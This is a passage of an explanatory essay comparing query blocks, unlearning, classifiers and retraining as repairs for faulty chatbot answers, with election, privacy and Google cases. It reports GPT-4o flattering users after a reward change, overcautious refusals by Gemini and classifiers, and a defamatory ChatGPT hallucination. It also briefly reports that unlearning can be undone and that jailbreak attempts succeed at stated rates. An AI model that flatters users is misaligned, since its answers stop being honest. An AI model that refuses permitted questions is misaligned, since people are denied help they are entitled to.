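Sometimes a company wants the model to lose information, such as a private person's details, and has no correct answer to put in its place. Retraining without that material would be the surest way to remove it, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods aim for a similar result with a short extra round of training. The simplest method reverses the usual training step, so that the model becomes less likely to produce a given text instead of more likely. Most versions also train on material the model should keep.

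Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that the target material often remains in a model after unlearning. In one experiment, unlearning reduced a model's accuracy on the target material from 78.9% to 71.0%. Accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell almost as much, from 65.5% to 58.5%. A single pass of training on the target material then brought accuracy on that material back to about 77%.

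Recovery after retraining on the same material isn't surprising, since a model that had never seen it would also improve. But Xu and colleagues also looked at the model's internal numbers and found that a single round of unlearning had left them largely unchanged. Training on other material also restored performance, but more slowly. When they made as many as 100 removal requests in sequence, some models got worse at everything, and not all of those recovered.

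A model can relearn unlearned material by accident. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made a model unlearn ten of these authors, then trained it a little more on harmless questions. Training on questions about the ten authors' birthplaces or jobs did little to bring back their names. The names returned much more readily after training on questions that asked for other authors' full names in the same sentence pattern. A company that makes its chatbot unlearn a customer's name could therefore undo the unlearning by later training it on similarly worded questions, even if none of them contain that customer's data.

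Yoon and colleagues cite several studies in which supposedly unlearned material came back, even without further training, when researchers rephrased or translated a question. To prevent this, they rewrote the material in many different sentence patterns before unlearning it, which made the names harder to recover and did less damage to the rest of the model. A program can generate these variants before the repair, and unlike a blocklist, they need no maintenance afterwards.

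### Changing what the model reads

Developers can also remove unwanted material from the data before training a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. These models did much worse on questions about that subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and about as well on other questions. Restoring the knowledge through deliberate retraining was also far harder than it was for models protected by other methods. Rewording a question should help little, because the model has learned much less about the subject. But the models could still use the missing information if somebody put it in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search would need another safeguard.

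Filtering the training data is too slow to fix a fault that users have already found, because it only affects the next model trained from scratch. A poorly designed filter also removes useful pages, as the word list used to filter C4 did.

For questions about facts, it is often easier to give the model a good source when someone asks. The product searches a chosen collection, adds the best passages to the prompt and tells the model to answer from them. Google did this with official voting data in 2026. A company can correct an answer by correcting the source page, without any training. This is the only repair here that suits facts that change every few weeks.

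The search is the weak point. Penha and colleagues found that rewording queries made retrieval systems perform about 20% worse on average. If the search misses the right passage, the model may answer from the wrong one, as Copilot did with the German question about election appeals. Even with the right passage, the model can misread it or rely on what it learned in training instead. A limited collection also leaves some questions without an answer, though the product can then at least say that it found nothing.

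### Classifiers trained on written rules

Developers can also train a classifier outside the model. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from early 2025. Anthropic wrote rules, which it called a constitution, for what content to allow and block, mainly about chemical, biological and similar weapons. A language model then generated many examples of each kind, in different styles and languages, and Anthropic used them to train classifiers that check users' messages and the model's answers. To widen the coverage, staff change the rules and generate new examples, which takes longer than adding a keyword but can cover thousands of wordings at once.

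In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's restrictions from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. An early version refused so many harmless questions that it was unusable. In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor that runs a check requiring little computing on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more demanding check. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a small fraction of the computing the earlier classifiers used.

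In a million ordinary conversations, that is a drop from 3,800 extra refusals to about 500. As in the hypothetical block on "liver", the refusals probably affect mainly a small group, in this case biology students and laboratory staff.

Other developers have since published similar systems. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open multilingual classifier whose written rules have thousands of subcategories. Each harmful category comes with harmless examples close to the boundary, which a keyword list lacks. The classifier returns only a verdict of safe or unsafe and the most likely category. Developers can trace a mistake to a subcategory and generate more examples for it.

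Such a classifier is only as good as the labels on its examples. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that giving several models detailed written definitions reduced their disagreements by a factor of up to 57. The models also followed the definitions more closely than human labellers, who tended to fall back on intuition. But the models can agree and still be wrong, because a badly written definition will lead them all to make the same mistake.

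### When the training itself goes wrong

Two well-known faults show how changes to a model can cause new problems. In February 2024 users found that Google's Gemini was drawing historical figures with implausible ethnicities, including Black and Asian people in German uniforms from 1943. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

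Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of Google Search, wrote in a company post the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. He did not say whether "tuned" meant further training or hidden additions to users' prompts.

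Blocking the reported prompts would have achieved little, because the same fault affected pictures of soldiers, popes and the American founders. Google had no better version to go back to, so within days of the complaints it switched the feature off, even for people who wanted a picture of a family at dinner. The repair took about six months, and the feature began to return in late August with a new image model, at first only for paying subscribers.

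OpenAI recovered much faster in April 2025. On Friday 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised everything they wrote, including some plainly bad ideas. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which reduced the praise, and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

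OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, and together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company's other tests looked good and none of them measured flattery, so it released the update.

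Blocking specific questions could not have contained the flattery, which can appear in an answer to almost anything. Changing the prompt helped within hours but left the model itself the same. Restoring the old version removed the cause. OpenAI could do that so quickly only because the fault was new, since rolling back doesn't fix a fault that every earlier version shares.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a fix that lies between prompting and retraining. The deployer adds a short prefix, made of trained numbers instead of words, before each prompt to make the model less toxic or biased. The prefix reduced toxicity and bias somewhat less than LoRA, a common form of inexpensive fine-tuning, but needed about 200 times fewer trained numbers. Developers train the prefix to make an old model behave more like an existing safer one, so it can't supply an answer that no model gets right.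 The paper presents it as a stopgap between major releases.

### The same fault, repaired both ways

No study appears to have compared the two fixes on the same fault in a real product, by blocking the question in one copy, retraining another, and asking both the same reworded questions. Companies could run this comparison privately, but none of those mentioned here has published one. Most of the evidence therefore comes from separate tests with different models and questions.

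The closest comparison is in Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, which compares unlearning with prompts and filters on three standard tests. In the first, the aim was to make a model answer as if it had never encountered the Harry Potter books. A one-paragraph instruction roughly halved a small Llama 2 model's familiarity score, and a short round of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction also did more damage to unrelated answers. The model's score on a common-sense test fell from 57.7% to 18.9% with the instruction, but only to 55.7% with fine-tuning.

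The second test used the same invented authors as Yoon and colleagues did. The instruction had no effect, but a plain keyword filter on the authors' names stopped between 92% and 100% of the answers it should have stopped, depending on how many authors were on the list, and none of the others. Thaker and colleagues point out that this was partly luck, because nearly every question in the set contains exactly one author's name. Real users would also ask about an author without giving the name, as in "the novelist from Kuwait City".

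The third test comes closest to a fair comparison. The model should do badly on multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and as well as before on ordinary college questions. The unlearning method, RMU, changes the model. The filter uses a second model to check whether each question would suit a general college exam, and if it wouldn't, prompts the first model to answer wrongly.

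| Questions answered correctly | Unchanged model | After unlearning (RMU) | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (lower is better) | 63.7% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (lower is better) | 44.0% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| Hazardous chemistry (lower is better) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary virology (higher is better) | 52.4% | 25.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary computer security (higher is better) | 65.0% | 45.0% | 64.0% |
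| General knowledge (higher is better) | 58.1% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

Changing the model with RMU lowered the score on hazardous biology much more than the filter did (random guessing would score 25%). But RMU also lowered the score on ordinary virology almost to the level of guessing, while the filter left most virology answers unaffected. RMU didn't change the chemistry score, which suggests that its training never covered that subject. The filter could be applied to chemistry with no extra work.

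Thaker and colleagues took the unlearning scores from earlier work but tuned their own prompts by trial and error, which may have favoured the filter. They also assumed that users ask plain questions and don't reword them after a refusal, yet changing the model ought to have its biggest advantage against persistent rewording. The models they used dated from 2023 and early 2024 and were much weaker than the ones companies now run.

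## When is a block worth its cost?

A deployer can block a question today and retrain the model over the following weeks, so it rarely has to choose between the two. The harder decision is whether to withhold answers in the meantime, and for how long.

The main argument for a block is speed. In 2024 Amazon had an override for questions about Kamala Harris ready within two hours of the video, while Google took about six months to start bringing back Gemini's pictures of people. An exact-match rule also treats the same words the same way every time, and it can't spoil answers to unrelated questions, which retraining can do. If the rule is a mistake, deleting it restores the answers.

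Broader rules are less predictable. Presumably nobody at Moonshot expected its filter to refuse questions about Nintendo. And deleting an entry is easy only when somebody knows why it is there.

A refusal can also do less harm than a bad answer. If a chatbot refuses to give an election date, the voter has to look it up, but a wrong date may cause them to miss the election.

### Refusing voters

Democracy Reporting International has made this argument since 2024. In its report on Sri Lanka, it calls refusal "often the safest option" for questions about election procedures and describes Gemini's and Copilot's earlier refusals as "low-risk and responsible". It wants companies to train their chatbots to decline questions about voting and politics and send people to official sources, rather than block the questions. If companies don't do this, it wants them to at least follow Sri Lanka's election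 guidelines, which forbid AI programs from spreading false information about candidates or parties.

Stanusch and colleagues argue that companies should add a block on critical topics "unless other effective safeguards are proposed," and they want it to work equally well in every language. They worry that chatbots will misinform voters by accident and that campaigners will use them to write propaganda.

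Better models weaken the case for blocking election questions to prevent mistakes more than the case for blocking them to prevent propaganda. A chatbot that gets every deadline right will misinform fewer voters, but it may also write a more persuasive leaflet telling people not to vote. Still, blocking the whole subject of elections is a clumsy way to prevent that leaflet, because it also blocks questions like "How do I register?"

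The effect of accuracy is easy to put into numbers. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *H* the harm a wrong answer does, and *B* what a user loses when the product withholds a correct one. Refusing every question does less harm than answering if

w × H > (1 − w) × B

which is the same as

H / B > (1 − w) / w

In March 2024, 42% of Copilot's answers about voting procedure were at least partly wrong. Refusing was the better choice if giving a wrong answer was more than about 1.4 times as bad as withholding a correct one. A year later in Sri Lanka, Gemini gave 37 correct answers and five false or misleading ones, which raises the threshold to 7.4. An error rate of 1% would raise it to 99.

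The threshold also depends on how answers are graded. When people asked in Tamil how to register, all four chatbots said they could do it at a regional office, which wasn't possible for that election. Democracy Reporting International graded those answers as partly correct, although they could have kept somebody from voting. Gemini gave six partly correct answers in all, and counting them as wrong lowers its threshold from 7.4 to 3.4.

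A wrong answer about a registration deadline can lose someone their vote, which is surely worse than having to open another website seven times, so blocking that question is worthwhile even at a ratio of 7.4. A wrong answer about how many councillors Sri Lanka elects does most people almost no harm. This supports blocking some election questions and answering others, whereas Google and Microsoft tried to block the whole subject.

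How much harm a refusal does depends on where the user goes next. The Sri Lankan Election Commission had no current list of candidates on its website, so voters sent there for one would not have found it. Other voters might have opened another chatbot. In that test, the other three chatbots all had higher error rates than Gemini, so blocking Gemini alone could have led to more wrong answers.

### Harmless questions that get no answer

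In March 2025, Android Authority asked Gemini who was president of various countries, "from the US to Germany", and how long a particular politician had been in office. Gemini refused to answer these questions, but it gave a thoughtful account of the dispute between China and Taiwan, a much harder subject. ChatGPT answered all the political questions. This was one journalist's test, but it suggests that Google's rule depended on whether a question mentioned office-holders and very little on how likely Gemini was to get it wrong.

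Gemini also declined to explain how to pick a lock, even for a user locked out of their own house, and suggested calling a locksmith or the landlord. That reply is more useful than a canned refusal because it helps with the user's problem.

A chatbot can also avoid a question without refusing it. In Sri Lanka, Democracy Reporting International told the chatbots about a concern, such as workers' rights, and asked which party to vote for. It judged all of Gemini's answers unbiased, but Gemini said little more than that parties have different policies and voters should review them. Such answers get a perfect score if a test measures only bias.

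Researchers measure needless refusals with collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous. A typical question in XSTest, an early collection, is how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of the same kind. The questions are deliberately difficult, so a model that refuses 10% of them will refuse far fewer than 10% of everyday questions. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% for its 2026 classifiers is easier to relate to ordinary use because it comes from real traffic.

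Such collections can also miss query-level blocks entirely, because researchers often send the questions to a model through its API, where a block on the public product, like Google's on elections, may not apply. To measure how often a block stops harmless questions, someone has to ask the same questions through both the API and the public product and count those that only the public product refuses.

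### Answers about some presidents and not others

Which answers a block withholds sometimes matters more than how many it withholds. In autumn 2025, Jay Peters reported in The Verge that Google was withholding AI answers about Donald Trump's mental health. A search for "does trump show signs of dementia" produced the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search."

Google treated Trump differently from other presidents, but the contrast was less clear-cut than some headlines suggested. Gülen (2025), in *Google AI blocks Trump dementia query summaries*, reports that the same question about Joe Biden also got no Overview. But AI Mode wrote a summary for Biden, while it gave only ten links for Trump. For Barack Obama, Google wrote summaries in both Overviews and AI Mode.

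Lubin's *Google AI Overview appears to block results*, in The Independent, reports a sharper difference. The search "is trump in cognitive decline" got no Overview, while the same search with Biden's name did. But when Lubin repeated The Verge's search, the message about a missing Overview no longer appeared. In MobileSyrup's *Google potentially hiding AI Overview searches about Trump’s mental state*, the reporter got no Overviews for any question about either president, but did get one about Justin Trudeau's relationship with Katy Perry.

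Google told The Independent that its systems "automatically determine where an AI response will be useful" and that this was "not always 100 percent consistent". For some topics, such as current events, AI Mode may show only links. The company didn't say whether that had happened here.

*Google appears to be throttling AI searches* (Kennedy, 2025) quotes Peters, who suggested that Google may have worried about getting a sensitive subject wrong or about how the president would react. That week, Google's YouTube had agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his account.

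Google's rule against Overviews for hard news could also explain much of the pattern. A sitting president's health is in the news constantly, a recent president's fairly often, and Obama's hardly ever. Google likewise withheld answers most often for Trump and least often for Obama. Someone could test this explanation by asking about the health of other serving leaders, and by asking flattering questions about Trump as well as damaging ones. If Google withheld those answers too, the news rule would be the more likely cause. None of these reports describes such a test.

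A similar dispute arose a year later, a week before the 2026 midterms. Google's AI Mode named Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that when asked about 2020, AI Mode told users to consult the Federal Election Commission's results. *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026) reports that the Gemini app, when tested, identified Biden as the 2020 winner.

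One writer accused Google of having "specifically prevented" AI Mode from naming Biden. Google blamed a "technical gap". It said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. It said the 2020 election had caused a problem, as had the 2022 Senate races.

In *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) guesses that the check failed and AI Mode then sent users elsewhere by default. This fits the fact that AI Mode gave the same non-answer to "Did Joe Biden win in 2020?" and to the same question about Trump. It also fits the fact that the user who first posted the problem had got no answer about whether Senator Lisa Murkowski, who last ran in 2022, was up for re-election.

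It doesn't explain why journalists who connected through other countries got Biden's name. Perhaps Google ran the check only for American users, who were about to vote, but it hasn't said so. AI Mode was naming Biden again by Wednesday evening, about 19 hours after the first screenshot.

If Molloy is right, nobody had put the 2020 election on a blocklist. But users saw that AI Mode would name the winner when Trump won and not when he lost, and he has spent years falsely claiming that he won in 2020. This one missing answer would barely change a count of overblocking, but it gave people a reason to distrust everything else AI Mode told them about the midterms.

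The US government's chatbot, on America.gov, had a similar problem that September. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it answered some users' questions about the 2020 election and refused others. Those users had more reason to suspect a motive, since Trump's administration ran the chatbot.

### When someone wants a correction

Someone a chatbot has described wrongly may not be satisfied if it just stops answering questions about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct any that is wrong. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints that test how this requirement applies to ChatGPT.

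The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI admitted it couldn't correct the answer. It could filter prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block everything else about them.

The second complaint is about a much worse error. A Norwegian man who had never been a public figure asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. None of this was true, but ChatGPT correctly stated his home town and the number and sex of his children. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply, according to noyb (2025).

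A block on his name would stop most people from seeing the story, but it would also stop ChatGPT from helping him with his own CV. noyb instead asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about him. It also wants a limit on how OpenAI processes his data until the case is over. Blocking his name might be the practical way to impose that limit, though noyb doesn't propose it.

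Fine-tuning may be hard here because corrections to a model often fail when someone rewords the question, and because there are no public facts about this man for the model to learn. It should answer "Who is he?" by saying it doesn't know, and OpenAI would have to teach it to say that about millions of other private people too. noyb accepts that ChatGPT may be less likely to repeat the story now that it can search the web.

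A separate Dutch complaint shows how hard it is for OpenAI to find one person's information in its training data. Somebody asked the company for all the personal data it had used to train its models. OpenAI replied that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone. It also promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs, which does not change models it has already trained. The *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) from Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, treats the complaint as settled because the person raised no further objection. The Commission did not rule on whether OpenAI had done enough.

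The Irish regulator is now also handling both of noyb's cases. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that the first complaint was not its alone to handle, and that the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed that complaint as pending in late October 2026, two and a half years after noyb filed it. The Norwegian complaint was also pending in November, according to noyb.

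The regulator may first have to decide whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement reads as fact or fiction. By that test, the story about the Norwegian man probably counts as personal data, since ChatGPT presented it as biography and mixed in true details. But if the regulator disagrees, the man may have no right to a correction under the GDPR, and a block could be the most he can get.

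### What outsiders can't check

When an answer disappears, deployers rarely say whether they blocked it, how broad the rule is, which languages it covers, or when they will review the rule. Without this information, outsiders can't tell a political decision from an automatic one, and they may learn of a change only by chance, as AI Forensics did with Copilot.

Even a little disclosure can let outsiders check a company's explanation. In 2025 Google said only that its systems are not always consistent, which would fit any result. In 2026 it named the check that had failed and the other races affected. Anyone could then have checked this by asking AI Mode about Senate races in 2022, at least until the repair was finished.

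European law may force companies to tell regulators more. ChatGPT came under additional obligations in the EU's Digital Services Act in August 2026 (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, The Irish Times, 2026). Copilot was already subject to stricter rules as part of the Bing search engine, and in 2024 the European Commission asked Microsoft for internal documents about it. But Microsoft's answers aren't public, so users learned nothing from them. Stanusch and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of content moderation covers material that users provide. That definition doesn't clearly cover a company's decision to withhold an answer its own model would have written.

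### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives last year's deadline for postal votes. Every day 1,000 people ask about it in various wordings, and all of them get the wrong date. The product has no web search, so the company can't fix the answer by correcting a source page. Retraining and testing the model takes 20 days, after which 100 people a day still get the wrong date. A block is ready immediately and catches 800 of the 1,000 questions. It also withholds 300 good answers a day to other questions, such as how to fill in a postal ballot.

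| Choice (invented figures, first 30 days) | Wrong answers shown | Good answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 30,000 | 0 |
| Retraining alone | 21,000 | 0 |
| Block alone | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Block until the retrained model passes its tests | 5,000 | 6,000 |

Compared with retraining alone, adding the temporary block prevents 16,000 wrong answers but withholds 6,000 good ones. The block is therefore worth having if a wrong answer is more than 0.375 times as harmful as a missing good one. A wrong deadline easily meets that condition.

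A faster repair reduces the gain from a block but doesn't change the ratio of wrong answers prevented to good answers withheld. If the company could restore an earlier model within a day, the block would prevent 800 wrong answers and withhold 300 good ones. That gain might be too small to justify writing and testing the rule.

The breadth of the block matters much more. If the company blocked every question about elections, it might catch all 1,000 questions a day but also withhold 10,000 good answers. For the block to be worthwhile, a wrong answer would have to be at least ten times as bad as a missing good one. A wrong answer about a deadline may be that bad, but wrong answers to most election questions aren't.

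The choice also changes if the model usually gets the date right. With 50 wrong answers a day and 950 correct ones, the same narrow block stops 40 wrong answers and withholds 1,060 good ones, including the 300 about other matters. That raises the threshold to 26.5 good answers withheld for each wrong one stopped. A company that has only seen a screenshot of one wrong answer doesn't know how often the model gets the date wrong, so it should ask the model the question a few dozen times before blocking anything.

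Forgetting to remove the block can also erase its benefit. Once the retrained model is running, the block stops only 80 wrong answers a day and withholds 1,020 correct ones. If a wrong answer and a withheld correct answer count as equally bad, leaving the block on for 11 extra days cancels out its earlier benefit. If a wrong answer is five times as bad, this takes about four months.

The block may also remove the pressure to retrain. Once complaints stop, the engineers may move on, and the temporary block may become permanent. In the first month, the block alone shows users far fewer wrong answers than retraining alone. But it lets through 200 wrong answers every day, compared with 100 for the retrained model, so the totals are equal after 180 days. Over a year, the block alone shows users 73,000 wrong answers and withholds 109,500 good ones, while retraining alone shows them 54,500 wrong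 answers and withholds no good ones.

### Conditions for using one

These figures suggest some conditions for a block. The first is that the company has scheduled a repair and specified the test that the new model must pass, with the block off, before the rule is removed. A ticket to "improve election answers" wouldn't be enough.

Each rule also needs one named owner to receive complaints about it and decide whether it stays. A team's shared mailbox is a poor substitute because everyone can assume someone else is reading it.

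An expiry date gives the owner a reason to review the rule. The block shouldn't always switch off automatically on that date, because it might be the day before an election and the fault might still be there. If a wrong answer would be dangerous, it's better for the date to trigger a new test, and for a manager to be told if nobody runs it. For something like "disregard", the block can lapse.

Before release, the deployer should test the rule on paraphrases, in every language the product supports, and on obvious counterparts, such as the other candidate, the previous president or the election four years earlier. Testing counterparts would have taken little effort and could have spared Amazon its trouble over Harris. If a counterpart gets a different result, the deployer can widen the block, drop it, or at least prepare an honest explanation.

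Users should be able to find out that a block exists. For a block on questions about voting dates, for example, a short public entry could give the subject, start date, reason, languages covered and next review date, and the message users see when a question is blocked could link to it. Publishing the exact patterns used to block questions about weapons would help people get round the rules, so those entries should give only a general description. A notice that named a private person would repeat the damage the block was meant to limit, so the company could publish only the number of such blocks and tell the person concerned.

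Some blocks will never be replaced by a repair. If no answer to a request would be acceptable, the block can stay, though its owner still has to check which other requests it blocks. A deployer that can't retrain its rented model can still report the fault to the developer, change the prompt, supply a better source or switch to another model. If none of these works, it should decide whether the block is worth keeping permanently. In the example, a permanent block is still better than doing nothing, since over a year it prevents 292,000 wrong answers and withholds 109,500 good ones.
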